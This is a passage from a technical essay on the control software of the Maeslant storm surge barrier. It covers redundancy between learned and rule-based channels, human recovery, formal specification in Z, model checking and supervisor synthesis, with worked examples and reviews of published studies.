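A *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data, is a natural candidate for channel A. It may forecast better than any written rule, but nobody can plausibly claim it is perfect. A second learned component is a weak backup for it. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained neural networks to recognise characters and objects in small images, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting values. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60. If two channels with a pfd of 0.01 had that correlation, both would fail in 0.0001 + 0.6 × 0.0099 of demands, or about 0.6%, so the second would prevent only about four in ten of the first channel's failures.

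Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then performed worse. Feeding the networks different views of an object, as different sensors would, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. These were early experiments on simple tasks, so the figure of 0.60 does not apply to other systems, but they show that separate training does not guarantee independence.

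A small written rule is more likely to fail on different occasions from the learned component. If the rule can trigger the action by itself, the pair works like "either of two" and has fewer wrong holds. Letting the rule block the action instead gives fewer wrong acts, like "both of two", but adds wrong holds. A rule that wrongly blocks 1 demand in 100 would almost double the wrong holds of the channel in the voting example.

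A small rule that made neither error would make the learned component unnecessary, so in practice the rule can settle only the clear cases. It might force a closure above a very high water level, forbid one below a very low level, and leave everything in between to the learned component. At the Maeslant barrier, the docks have to fill a couple of hours before the gates move out, so a rule based on the current sea level could act too late. A rule based on the forecast would act in time, but it would fail together with the learned component whenever their shared forecast is wrong.

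Much of the research on guards for learned systems, a field called *runtime assurance*, concerns robots, which can often stop safely. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for a robot arm. (A barrier certificate is a mathematical function used to show that a system stays in a safe region.) When the monitor raises an alarm, the arm's motion command goes to zero and the brakes lock. The robot abandons its task, which is acceptable if the task can wait. A storm surge barrier has no such safe default, and a reactor shutdown system that does nothing leaves the reactor running.

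Even for robots, stopping may not be enough. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes whether a movement is permitted from whether a workable fallback is available. A robot carrying a mug towards a forbidden area can stop, but it still has to do something with the mug, and it can only put it down if a suitable surface is within reach. The survey also warns that one faulty sensor, model or clock can invalidate both the permission and the fallback.

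In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether acting on an alarm improves the chance of success. They ran two learned robot controllers in simulation, saved the state at regular points, and later returned to those points more than 128,000 times to try alternatives. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a moment from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. Adding the option of a scripted recovery movement raised the number to 34. In other conditions, the same movement made success less likely. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on what the system can do in response.

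They also compared stopping and restarting with never intervening, counting the time lost and the restarts needed. Failures were rare, so in most runs a monitor could only interrupt something that was going well. Even an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. None of the real monitors in the main comparison beat never intervening, although they mostly did well on the usual measures of accuracy and timing. The cost threshold implies that many more false alarms would be acceptable if an undetected failure could kill someone.

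Other recent work gives firm assurance about only one of the two errors. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) constructs a monitor whose false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay below a set limit over its whole period of use, but evaluates the monitor's accuracy by experiment. For a barrier that closes on an alarm, such a guarantee would limit needless closures, but the risk of flooding would still have to be assessed by testing. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into guards around learned controllers. The guards intervened at a rate of at most 0.5% and did not make the controllers less successful at their tasks. A low intervention rate is good evidence that a guard doesn't get in the way, but it doesn't show that the guard acts when it should.

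A monitor also needs as much scrutiny as the system it protects. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) calls the monitor safety-critical and points out that its sensors may not reveal the system's true state. For example, a car's sensor may recognise a dry road but be unable to distinguish an icy road from driving off the road. Even a perfectly programmed rule would then have to work from a reading that fits both situations.

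### Why the barrier's designers removed people, and why people came back

People were ruled out as the main channel because they were estimated to fail once in a thousand times at deciding on and carrying out a closure. Chaudron and colleagues report that the probability of BOS failing to close the barrier had to be below 1 in 10,000, and of failing to open it below 1 in 100,000. If those targets were realistic, a human operator would have been ten times too unreliable for closing and a hundred times for opening.

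The comparison used an estimate for people and a target for software. When analysts reassessed the whole barrier in 2003, they put its pfd at about 1 in 10. Mooyaart writes that Rijkswaterstaat then relaxed the target to 1 in 100 and took two main measures to meet it: risk-based maintenance and formal *human recovery*, in which people follow a plan to repair the automatic system or take over from it when it fails during a demand.

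Mooyaart later asked five experts to rank possible improvements using a fault tree from 2005. The fault tree is a diagram used to calculate the barrier's failure probability from the failures of its parts. Without human recovery, it gave a pfd of 4 in 100. Human error contributed less than 5% of this, so automation had largely removed the human error it was meant to prevent. Hardware, software and common-cause failures made up most of the rest. The experts ranked human recovery from software failures first, and more realistic estimates of common-cause failure fifth. Mooyaart warns that the experts, looking back at an old analysis, may have been influenced by knowing which measures had since been adopted.

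People who are too unreliable to run a closure alone can still be valuable as a backup. To bring a pfd of 4 in 100 down to 1 in 100 without any other improvement, a recovery team would have to rescue three out of four failed closures, a far easier standard than 999 successes in 1,000. The team's task is also narrower, because if a valve sticks after BOS has ordered a closure, the team has to open the valve but doesn't have to judge whether the storm is dangerous.

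Giving the same team the power to cancel a closure is riskier. Suppose the automatic system fails in 1% of demands and the team rescues nine out of ten of those failures, which lowers the pfd to 0.1%. If the team also wrongly cancels 1 in 200 correct closures, the pfd rises to about 0.6%. If it wrongly cancels more than about 1 in 110, the city would be safer without the team. As with robot monitors, a low rate of mistaken interference can outweigh many rescues, because correct closures are much more common than failed ones.

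### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known argument for having a person decide comes from the night of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when satellites reported one American missile launch and, soon afterwards, four more. He told his commander that the system was giving false information. He was right, and the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a launch.

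Petrov used information that the satellite system did not. He had learned to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and he did not fully trust the new system, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing. In effect, he required two different channels to agree.

Petrov's reasons were good but not conclusive. The radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes was weak evidence against an attack, and a real attack could have begun with a few missiles. He put his confidence at only 50/50. If the attack had been real, the same judgement would have been a wrong hold. People remember this case because it ended well, so we can't learn much from it about how often human judgement beats a warning system.

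He also probably wasn't the only thing that prevented a war. Several levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. If so, holding off was sensible at 50/50 odds, because better evidence was coming and a wrong act could have been catastrophic. A human veto suits decisions like that. At the barrier, waiting for certainty uses up the hours needed to close it, so people are more useful for making a closure happen than for stopping one.

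### Time, practice and deference

A person can help only if there is time to understand the problem. Petrov had minutes, and according to a press account kept by the National Security Archive, he could relax only when the supposed time of impact had passed, about 23 minutes later. The pilots of the 737 MAX had seconds between one MCAS activation and the next. In December 2023, the barrier's full team had assembled about seventeen hours before the gates moved, which was long enough to find a fault and try more than one repair. There is less time later in a closure, when the gates are on the bottom and the river is rising behind them.

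Practice is harder to provide. If demands come at random about once in ten years, someone who works at the barrier for ten years has a 37% chance of never experiencing one. Full automation makes this worse, since even those who experience a demand may only watch. People therefore have to gain experience of recovery from drills with deliberate faults, and a team's success in an easy drill is weak evidence that it would cope in harder conditions, such as at night in a storm.

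A team that defers to the software is hard to detect in advance. If the software is right on 99 demands out of 100, a team that always agrees with it will be right just as often and will look competent while adding nothing. Agreeing is also easier than objecting. Petrov was certain that nobody would have criticised him for reporting an attack, and he received no reward for doubting one. If a team accepts the software's decision in eight failures out of ten and correctly overrides it in the other two, a 1% probability of failure on demand falls only to 0.8%.

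The team is more likely to notice an error if it has measurements the software does not use and writes down its own judgement before seeing the software's. Reviewers can then count how often the two judgements differ, including in ordinary storms, and check which was right. A team that has never disagreed with the software may be deferring to it. The team should also have clear authority to start a closure by hand.

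## Write a complete specification of the decision rule

A recovery team can recognise a software mistake only if it knows what the software should have done. Programmers, testers and reviewers also need to know this, and they must all agree on it. A *formal specification* describes the required behaviour in a mathematical language with one exact meaning, so careful readers can't interpret the rule differently.

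A decision rule written in prose is seldom complete. A simplified closing rule might be "Close the barrier when the forecast exceeds 3.00 m at Rotterdam or 2.90 m at Dordrecht." Read literally, this rule would have kept the barrier open in December 2023, when the forecast for Rotterdam was 3.00 m, unless the unrounded figure was slightly higher or the forecast for Dordrecht exceeded 2.90 m. The rule also leaves out how far ahead to look, what to do without a forecast for Dordrecht, and when to reopen the barrier.

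### A small closing rule

The following rule is invented for illustration and is far simpler than the one in BOS. The rule runs every ten minutes. *R* and *D* are the highest water levels forecast for Rotterdam and Dordrecht in the next 24 hours, in whole centimetres above NAP. Each operation has a *precondition*, which must be true for the operation to happen, and a *result*. *gates*′ is the value of *gates* after the operation.

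| Operation | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Close | *gates* = docked and (*R* ≥ 300 or *D* ≥ 290) | *gates*′ = closed |
| Hold | *gates* = docked and *R* < 300 and *D* < 290 | *gates*′ = docked |

With the gates docked, each of the two forecasts either reaches its limit or stays below it, which gives four combinations. Three lead to Close and one to Hold, so every combination has exactly one outcome.

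Suppose the designer had instead written "close if both forecasts reach their limits, hold if both stay below". The rule would not specify an outcome when only one forecast reaches its limit, and the barrier's behaviour would then depend on how the programmer had handled that case. Van den Brink and de Goederen consider it very unlikely that only Dordrecht reaches its limit, so decades of operation might never expose that gap, although comparing the preconditions would reveal it in a minute.

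### Bad readings, a deadline and a changing forecast

The small rule assumes that both forecasts always arrive. To drop that assumption, we call a forecast usable if it exists and is less than an hour old. The overall forecast is then *high* if at least one usable forecast reaches its limit, *low* if both are usable and below their limits, and *unknown* otherwise. Each city's forecast can be at or above its limit, below it, or unusable, which gives nine combinations. Five are high, one is low and three are unknown.

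Groote and Volk (2025) treat sensors in the same way in *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour*. They specified a controller for the Princess Marijke locks, a Dutch complex that includes a flood barrier, and made "failed" one of the values that every sensor can report. If the sensor that compares the water levels on either side of a lock gate fails, the controller treats the levels as unequal and keeps the gate shut.

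A storm surge barrier also needs time to prepare, so the larger rule has three states: at rest, ready (the docks are full and the gates afloat) and closed. For simplicity, each movement counts as one step. A *trigger* sends the gates out. It is on if the sea at the barrier has reached 200 cm or a stored deadline has arrived, and off otherwise. The deadline falls two hours before the water is forecast to reach a limit. In December 2023 the gates took about 80 minutes to leave their docks and settle on the bottom, so two hours leaves about 40 minutes to spare. The software has to store the deadline because the forecast may be missing when the deadline arrives.

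Two gauges on each side of the barrier measure the water level, and the rule ignores any reading more than 20 minutes old. If the sea gauges give different readings, the trigger uses the higher one. One faulty gauge can therefore send the gates out too early, but only when the barrier is ready.

The same policy would be dangerous for reopening, because a single bad reading could lift the gates at the height of the surge. If the two gauges on one side differ by more than 20 cm, or neither is usable, the reopening rule therefore treats the water level on that side as unknown and waits for the next low tide in the tide table.

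| State | Condition | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Forecast low | None | At rest |
| At rest | Forecast high or unknown | Fill the docks | Ready |
| Ready | Trigger on | Send out and sink the gates | Closed |
| Ready | Trigger off, forecast low | Drain the docks | At rest |
| Ready | Trigger off, forecast high or unknown | None | Ready |
| Closed | Both levels known, river at least as high as sea | Raise the gates | Ready |
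| Closed | Both levels known, river lower | None | Closed |
| Closed | A level unknown, low tide reached | Raise the gates | Ready |
| Closed | A level unknown, low tide not reached | None | Closed |

If the forecast drops while the barrier is getting ready, the barrier returns to rest. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, describes how BOS can make a similar reset when a new forecast no longer predicts extreme water levels. Once the gates have gone out, the invented rule ignores the forecast until they are up again.

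In an earlier draft, the rules were simply "return to rest when the forecast drops" and "send the gates out when the trigger comes on". Both conditions can occur in the same ten minutes, and the draft then required two incompatible actions. The table gives priority to the trigger, because a forecast that has just fallen by a few centimetres is weak evidence of safety. But if the lower forecast had arrived ten minutes sooner, the barrier would have stayed open. Flood experts should decide whether that is acceptable, but without the specification a programmer would probably decide it by accident.

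To check the table, we go through every combination of three states, three forecast values, a trigger that is on or off, three results of comparing river and sea (one of which is "unknown"), and a low tide that has or hasn't come. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, and each matches exactly one row.

A rule can define an outcome for every case and still define a bad one. If the barrier is ready but has no forecast, no gauge readings and no stored deadline, it stays ready and never closes. Only people can help at that point, so the specification should also require a call to the team.

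The table contains a worse error that can't be found by checking decisions one at a time. After a surge, the barrier reopens and is ready again. But the stored deadline has passed, so the trigger is still on, and the gates go back down at the next decision. They come up as soon as the river is level with the sea, then go down again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

Fixing this requires the rule to erase the deadline whenever the barrier reopens or returns to rest. The rule should also count 200 cm as reached only while the sea is rising, because the sea may still be above that level when the gates come up. The specification then has to define "rising", including what happens when an earlier reading is missing. Errors like this appear only when someone follows a sequence of decisions, which takes a computer for a system of realistic size.

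### How the builders specified BOS

BOS belongs to safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the strictest of the four levels in the standard IEC 61508, which "highly recommends" formal methods for that level. The builders described the order of events in the language Promela, and the functions and data in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. A Z specification consists of *schemas*, which set out an operation's inputs, outputs, preconditions and results much as the first table above does.

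Goorden and colleagues reproduce the schema for sending a command to the barrier. It takes a task name, a parameter and the time of the command as input. Its preconditions include that the name belongs to a permitted set, with one value excluded, and that a certain condition is false. It outputs the message sent to the barrier's control system.

The builders did not treat every part of BOS equally strictly. Chaudron and colleagues describe four levels of formality:

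1. formal notes that make a prose specification more precise;
2. a complete formal specification;
3. informal reasoning about the system on the basis of a formal specification;
4. mathematical reasoning about the specification's properties, possibly with tools.

The operator screens received level 1, although some staff later chose to do more. Most modules received level 2. The builders took the scheduling of BOS's internal processes and its external communication to level 3 or almost to level 4, because mistakes there could leave programs waiting for each other forever or working with bad data. They did not prove any of the program code completely correct.

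Z allowed more variation in style than its users wanted. At first everyone wrote differently, and colleagues struggled to understand the schemas. Programmers wanted descriptions they could easily turn into code, while testers wanted conditions they could bring about and observe. The team eventually wrote a house style, like a coding standard, that fixed names and layout, separated preconditions from results, and put the new value of a variable on the left of each equation, as in *gates*′ = closed. Agreeing on it took a long time, and the team found little help in the literature or from the university that supported the project. Afterwards programmers and testers could settle disagreements by looking at the specification.

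A program called a type checker found simple mistakes in the Z text, such as undeclared variables. It could not find combinations of inputs for which the specification gave no outcome, so people had to look for them by hand, which was laborious. The check of 108 combinations above is a small example of that work.

The finished specification had about 20,000 lines, and the program had 450,000 lines of C++. The work took three years and about 25 person-years. Chaudron and colleagues report that the team delivered BOS on time and within budget, and estimate that formal methods did not raise the total cost, even including the time spent learning them.

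The builders found more errors by writing the formal specification than by checking it afterwards. They started from a prose specification with diagrams, and translating it into mathematics exposed many ambiguities, omissions and mistakes. This is a good reason to write a formal specification even if nobody intends to prove anything from it. It is weaker evidence against later checking, because the builders had little to check the Z text with beyond the type checker and their own reading.

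All these findings come from interviews with people who built BOS. Two of the three interviewers worked for the company that developed it. The interviewers took no measurements and had no similar project without formal methods to compare with BOS. The closest comparison is between modules within BOS. Most problems occurred in modules whose formal specification was missing or rushed, but those modules may have differed in other ways too, and haste alone can cause errors.

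### The decision rules that nobody formalised

The 20,000 lines leave out the most important part, a module called the BOS script that contains all the rules on when and how to operate the barrier. Goorden and colleagues found in 2022 that the script had never had a formal specification. Beers and colleagues mention a Z specification for an earlier step, the component that determines whether the water will rise too high. But what BOS should do next was described only in prose.

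Goorden and colleagues translated part of the script into models of 19 components and 95 requirements, as input for a method that constructs a controller automatically. They soon found that the documents mostly recorded a solution, written as steps in a fixed order. For example, BOS had to send a message to the harbour control centre, then raise the water in the docks, then open the dock doors. Such a list describes one way to reach the goal but doesn't show which steps really depend on earlier ones.

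The doors may open only when the water in the docks is fully raised. The researchers first wrote that the water could rise only after the harbour control centre had confirmed the message. BOS experts corrected them, explaining that BOS may start filling the docks without a confirmation. If none arrives within a set time, BOS gives a warning and carries on. The researchers therefore changed the condition from "confirmed" to "sent or confirmed".

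Under the first version, a broken connection to the harbour could have kept the docks dry during a surge. A mathematical proof would not have helped, because a program that waited forever for the confirmation would have satisfied its specification. Every precondition for a closure can cause a wrong hold, so each one needs a reason.

Groote and Volk made the same distinction for the flood barrier at the Princess Marijke locks. The controller checks that the traffic lights for ships are showing red before it opens the barrier, but before closing it, the controller checks only that it has sent the command to turn them red. If closing also required the lights to show red, a single failed light could keep the barrier open and let the land behind it flood.

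Program code is an even poorer record of intentions than a list of steps. At Rotterdam, the authoritative description of BesW, which controls the machinery, consists largely of 15,000 lines of low-level code. When Beers and colleagues translated it into a formal model, they found that if some pumps had failed, BesW could switch on more pumps than the power supply allows. The model also contradicted a requirement that experts had given them, and somebody who knew the barrier had to say which was right. The requirement turned out to be left over from an older document.

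Volk, Goorden and colleagues (2026), in *STORM_SAFE Formal Methods*, advise engineers to ask what a system must achieve before asking how. For the Maertenssas, a Flemish sluice, they collected 481 requirements from documents, controller code, interviews and their own experience. Parts of the model look complicated because the requirements follow the existing control logic. Copying an existing solution can carry its incidental features into the next system.

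Rijkswaterstaat now wants specifications that don't depend on the hardware, according to *Rijkswaterstaat*, Interreg North Sea's page about the agency's trials of formal methods. A rule such as "The doors may open only when the water is fully raised" will still apply on a new computer. Goorden and colleagues wrote out each part of their model in plain text, mathematical notation and the modelling language, and recorded the reasons for their choices.

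Even a set of clear, well-founded requirements may be incomplete. An earlier specification of the Princess Marijke locks omitted the rule that the flood barrier must not move in emergency mode. As a result, the controller that software generated from it could start the barrier's engines during an emergency. Simulation had not revealed this, and the controller's developers learned of it only when Groote and Volk told them. Groote and Volk recommend that independent teams write the requirements, since two teams are less likely to forget the same requirement.

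Writing the rule precisely can also reveal cases that nobody has decided. Groote and Volk asked experts whether the lights at a lock may turn green again before an emergency is over. The experts replied only that the question was interesting and relevant.

### When nobody can write the demand as a rule

Engineers can define a dangerous forecast as a number above a limit. Nobody can write a similar rule to identify a pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image, or a planned attack from the words of an email. A learned component has to recognise these, but engineers can still specify much of the system around it.

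Engineers can often define a demand exactly by what is happening in the world, even if they can't define it by what appears in the camera image. For automatic braking, a demand might be a person who will be in the car's path within two seconds at its present speed. On a test track, engineers can check this by measuring positions and speeds. Demands are harder to define when the system has to interpret language, because the definition itself depends on judgement. If an AI agent has to alert a company's security desk to signs of a planned attack, three experts could judge each test case separately, and any case they disagree on would count as undecided.

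Groote and Volk sort their 53 requirements into groups, and most of the distinctions also apply to learned systems. *Safety* requirements forbid an action in certain circumstances. For example, the agent might be allowed to write only to the security desk. An ordinary program can enforce this rule without interpreting the message.

*Causality* requirements state that every action must have a good reason. At the locks, the controller may open a gate only after a command to do so. The agent could similarly be required to quote the passage that caused the alarm. A program can verify that the passage exists in a file the agent has opened. This rules out invented evidence, but it does not detect when the agent has misunderstood a harmless sentence.

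Under a *liveness* requirement, the system must act when the conditions for an action are met. Once the learned component reports a pedestrian with a score above a set limit, the brakes must engage within a stated time. Once the agent decides to raise an alarm, the message must reach the desk within a minute, and a missing acknowledgement must not delay it. Everything after recognition can be specified as exactly as the closing rule.

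The specification can only limit how often recognition itself fails. Volk and colleagues set such a limit for the Princess Marijke flood barrier after finding that failed lights or a failed water-level sensor could prevent it from closing. An operator must be able to order a closure at any time, and the barrier must then close with a probability of 0.9999. Their requirement was meant for equipment failures, but a learned component can have one of the same form. For example, the agent could be required to report at least 99 of 100 planned attacks and raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files.

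A bound like this has no definite meaning without an *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of pedestrians by day and 50% at night. If one in ten of the pedestrians it encounters is out at night, it recognises about 94% overall, and if four in ten are, about 79%. The same detector could therefore pass or fail a 90% requirement depending on the profile. Separate bounds for day and night would prevent good results in easy conditions from hiding bad ones in hard conditions.

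The specification must also cover inputs that the component cannot judge. An image classifier normally gives an answer even when mud covers the lens, so it never outputs "unknown" unless the designer adds that option. The designer then has to specify how the system responds to "unknown", as with the missing forecast. The car might slow down and warn the driver, and the agent might pass an unreadable file to a person.

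With the closing rule, a reviewer can look up the correct action for any of the 108 combinations. A requirement to recognise 99 demands in 100 does not specify the correct action for a single image or email. The reviewer needs the separate definition of a demand to judge that case, and many cases to judge whether the system meets the requirement.

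## Check the design and the code by mathematical proof

The larger closing rule contained an error that made the gates rise and fall endlessly, and it showed up only when someone followed a sequence of decisions. In *model checking*, a computer follows such sequences and checks whether any state the model can reach violates a stated property.

### Model checking on a small controller

The following controller is a made-up example. After a command to close the barrier, it fills the dock until the water inside is level with the river, then opens the dock door so that the gate can float out. While the door is still shut, the river may rise or fall and make the levels unequal again.

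| State | Controller | Water levels | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting | Different | A close command arrives (go to 2) |
| 2 | Filling | Different | The dock fills (go to 3) |
| 3 | Filling | Equal | The river moves (go to 2) or the controller stops filling (go to 4) |
| 4 | Ready | Equal | The river moves (go to 5) or the door opens (go to 6) |
| 5 | Ready | Different | The door opens (go to 7) |
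| 6 | Door open | Equal | The gate floats out |
| 7 | Door open | Different | Water rushes through the door |

The safety property is that the controller never opens the dock door unless the levels match. The model checker starts in state 1, lists every state that is one step away, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It reaches all seven states, and state 7 violates the property. The checker then prints a path from state 1 to state 7, 1–2–3–4–5–7, which is called a *counterexample*. The dock fills, the controller records that the levels match, the river rises, and the controller opens the door because it relies on the outdated comparison. A test during which the river didn't rise would probably miss this error.

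We repair the design by making the controller return to filling when it is in state 5. State 7 then becomes unreachable, and the search proves that no run of the model, however long, violates the property.

A controller that never opened the door would also satisfy this safety property. To rule out a wrong hold, we need a liveness property, for example that the controller eventually carries out every close command. The repaired controller fails this property. The counterexample is a loop, 2–3–2–3, in which the river moves every time just before the controller stops filling. No test can run long enough to show that a command is never carried out, but the checker can show it by finding a path back to an earlier state with the command still pending.

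The designer could tell the checker to ignore runs in which the river moves every time. That is reasonable on most days, but the river keeps changing during a storm surge, which is when the controller has to work. Another solution is a timer. Beers and colleagues report that in BesW, the step that equalises the levels finishes when they match or when a timer runs out. If the invented controller opened the door when a timer ran out, it could violate the safety property, so engineers would have to decide how large a difference in level the door can withstand. A useful requirement also includes a deadline, since opening the door after a week would satisfy "eventually".

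The checker needs these properties as formulas. In the notation used for BesW, the safety property could be:

`[true* . levels_differ . (!levels_equal)* . open_door] false`

Here `true*` stands for any sequence of actions, and `(!levels_equal)*` for any sequence in which the sensors do not report equal levels. The word `false` means that no run may have this form. So once the sensors have reported different levels, the door must stay shut until they report equal levels.

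Liveness formulas need careful reading because they can require less than they seem to. Beers and colleagues illustrate liveness with a traffic light that must turn red after someone presses a button, but their formula requires only that turning red remains *possible* until it happens. The repaired dock controller would satisfy such a formula, because it can leave its loop whenever the river stays still for long enough.

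### What the builders of BOS checked

Real systems have many more than seven states. Ten components with four states each have about a million combinations, and twenty have about a trillion. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes this exponential growth, known as state explosion, as a basic limit on automatic verification.

The builders of BOS met this limit in the 1990s. They modelled the communication between BOS and the outside world, and the interaction of its modules, in Promela, and checked the models with the program Spin. They looked for *deadlock*, where processes wait for each other forever, and *livelock*, where processes stay busy but make no progress. Goorden and colleagues report that the builders used Spin on the design of three critical subsystems, which supervise the other subsystems, collect measurements and control the barrier's machinery.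 The builders followed published design rules to keep the whole system free of deadlock.

Spin exposed significant errors and omissions in early designs, and the analyses eventually showed that the models had no deadlock or livelock. Chaudron and colleagues name state explosion as the main obstacle to doing more with Spin. The absence of deadlock matters because a deadlock during a storm could leave the barrier open. But it does not show that BOS makes the right decision, since a program that always promptly decided to hold would also have no deadlock or livelock.

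Programmers then wrote the C++ code by hand from the specifications, and nobody completely proved any of it correct. The builders had expected deriving the code mathematically to take great effort for little benefit. They still thought so afterwards, because the programmers had introduced relatively few defects.

In *A Formal Verification Study on the Rotterdam Storm Surge Barrier*, Madlener, Smetsers and van Eekelen (2010) examined the component that determines whether the water level will be excessive. They translated its C++ code into the language of PVS, a theorem prover, and compared the translation with the Z specification. A theorem prover checks the steps of a logical argument, so it can cover every possible water level without listing them. Beers and colleagues report that the comparison revealed some discrepancies.

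A discrepancy is not necessarily dangerous, and the mistake may be in the specification rather than the code. But this component helps determine whether the barrier closes, and BOS had been in service for just over twelve years when the study came out. Either the discrepancies had remained after the original reviews and tests, or later changes had introduced them.

### A complete model of BesW

Beers and colleagues translated the design document for BesW, the program that operates the pumps, valves and doors, into about 5,000 lines of mCRL2, a language for modelling systems whose parts communicate. The model covers manual operation, test modes and failing hardware, and has about 5 × 10¹⁴ states. Examining them all at a million states a second would take about 16 years. To check a property, the mCRL2 tools instead simplify the model, combine it with the property into a system of equations,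 then simplify and solve that system. On a computer with 1.5 terabytes of memory, checking each property took less than forty minutes.

The researchers checked 40 properties drawn from the design document, their own understanding and conversations with experts on the barrier. Of these, 36 held immediately, including the property that the step "open door" finishes only if at least two switches indicate that the door is open.

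Three more statements held after rewording. Experts had said, for example, that gates in the dock door open when the water in the dock is below −2.4 m. The counterexamples showed that the ball joint must also be in its lowered position and the gates must not already be open. The experts had made another of the three false on purpose to test the method. They described when a catch on the dock door should fasten but left out the condition that the door must be closed, and the checker found the error. This is good evidence that the method can detect a missing condition, although one planted error isn't enough to tell how many others it would miss.

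The last property, the requirement left over from an older document, never held. The pump fault that could exceed the available power was found during modelling, before any proof.

At least one of the 36 successes is weaker than it sounds. Experts wanted the spring setting of the locomobile, the machine that moves the gate, to change to a value called K2 once the sinking gate is less than 3.5 m above the river bed. The formula requires only that any setting BesW sends at that point be K2, so a controller that sent nothing would pass. Beers and colleagues defend the formula by saying that BesW changes the setting anyway, but the formula does not prove this.

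The model also simplifies the real system in several ways:

- Water levels take only a few representative values.
- The checks leave out some combinations of failed pumps and valves.
- Each sensor measurement is a single value, without the calculations that produce it from many sensors.
- A command to a device is a single action, although the real signal may have to last for a set time.
- The model omits status messages, log messages and the data protocol between BesW and BOS.
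- BOS sends only sensible sequences of commands. It never orders a gate out while the dock door is shut, for example, although the design document would allow this.

Most of these choices are reasonable, but the last makes the results for BesW depend on how BOS behaves, and nobody had fully formalised the decision rules of BOS. If BOS sent commands in a bad order, the proofs would not show that BesW could handle them safely. The omitted combinations of failures also matter, because a shared cause such as a power fault could disable several pumps in the same storm.

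The model also includes the researchers' fixes for faults, so the proofs apply to a corrected design and not to the program now running at the barrier. That suits Rijkswaterstaat, which wants to specify a replacement. The agency keeps the model confidential for national security reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the checks, though they can read the 40 properties.

Visscher's *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software* is a similar study of BesL, the program that controls the locomobile. Visscher modelled the program from a document of more than 500 pages and took 17 properties to check from Rijkswaterstaat's documentation. The model includes faulty sensors but leaves out a few situations that made the number of states too large. Beers and colleagues add that some properties were impossible to check for the same reason. Most of the others held, but four were false because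 of errors in the description of the system. Finding these errors is useful because a new program based on that description could have contained them too.

### Computing a controller from its requirements

With model checking, engineers design a controller and then look for mistakes in it. In *supervisor synthesis*, an algorithm computes the controller, called a supervisor, from a model of everything the components could do and a list of requirements. The supervisor can prevent some events, such as the door opening, but not others, such as the river rising.

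The algorithm first removes every state that violates a requirement. It then removes every state from which an event the supervisor can't prevent could lead to a removed state, and every state from which the task can no longer be finished. It repeats this second step until no states are left to remove.

Suppose we give the algorithm the dock example, with "fill again" added as an option in state 5. State 7 violates the safety requirement and can be reached only by opening the door in state 5. The supervisor can prevent that, so the algorithm forbids opening the door there and keeps the option of filling again. This is the same repair we made by hand.

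If a worn latch could let the door spring open by itself in state 5, the algorithm would have to remove that state. It would then have to remove state 4 as well, because the river can always move. This would leave no route to state 6, so the algorithm would report that no controller can meet the requirements. The engineers would know they had to fix the latch, since no change to the software could help.

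Goorden and colleagues applied the method to part of the BOS decision script. The software computed a supervisor from their 19 component models and 95 requirements in a couple of seconds. The controlled system has about 8 million states and 40 million transitions. It is much smaller than the BesW model, partly because the researchers left out the communication software and the interface to the flood simulation, for which the method was unsuitable.

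The supervisor satisfies every modelled requirement by construction and restricts the system no more than necessary. It also guarantees that the system can always still finish its task. This is a weaker form of liveness than guaranteeing that it will finish, so the endless loop between filling and a moving river would be allowed. Engineers who want to rule out a wrong hold still have to check separately that the barrier closes in time.

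Choices made in modelling the components also affect how the controller behaves. The documents did not make clear whether BOS may order the docks to drain before they have finished filling. The researchers' model doesn't allow this, so a controller generated from it would have to finish filling the docks even if the forecast had dropped. Someone who knows the barrier should make that choice deliberately.

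Synthesis can handle larger systems. For the Maertenssas sluice, Volk and colleagues combined their 481 requirements with 370 component models, and the complete system had up to 8 × 10¹¹³ states. They computed the supervisor successfully, but the industrial controller they used for testing had only enough processing power and memory for eight gates. The generated code was also harder to read than code written by people, which matters for a system that must last for decades. Rijkswaterstaat already has trouble finding companies that fully understand the Z and Promela texts for BOS.

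### What a proof takes for granted

A proof shows that a program or a model meets a list of requirements. If the list omits a requirement, as happened with the emergency stop at the Princess Marijke locks, the proof will not reveal the omission. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, which is checking that the system does what is needed. Only validation can find a missing requirement, for instance through simulation or expert review.

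The model of the surroundings can also be wrong. Suppose we prove that BOS closes the barrier whenever its computed water level reaches 3.00 m. If the water model computes 2.80 m during a surge of 3.20 m, BOS can leave the barrier open without violating the proved property, and the land behind the barrier may flood.

For the Princess Marijke locks, Groote and Volk reduced their dependence on such assumptions about the equipment by modelling only the controller. In the model, sensors could report any value at any time, so the results also cover faulty sensors, but they can't show that a reading is correct. The model had 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states, and checking a requirement took between 4 minutes and 31 hours.

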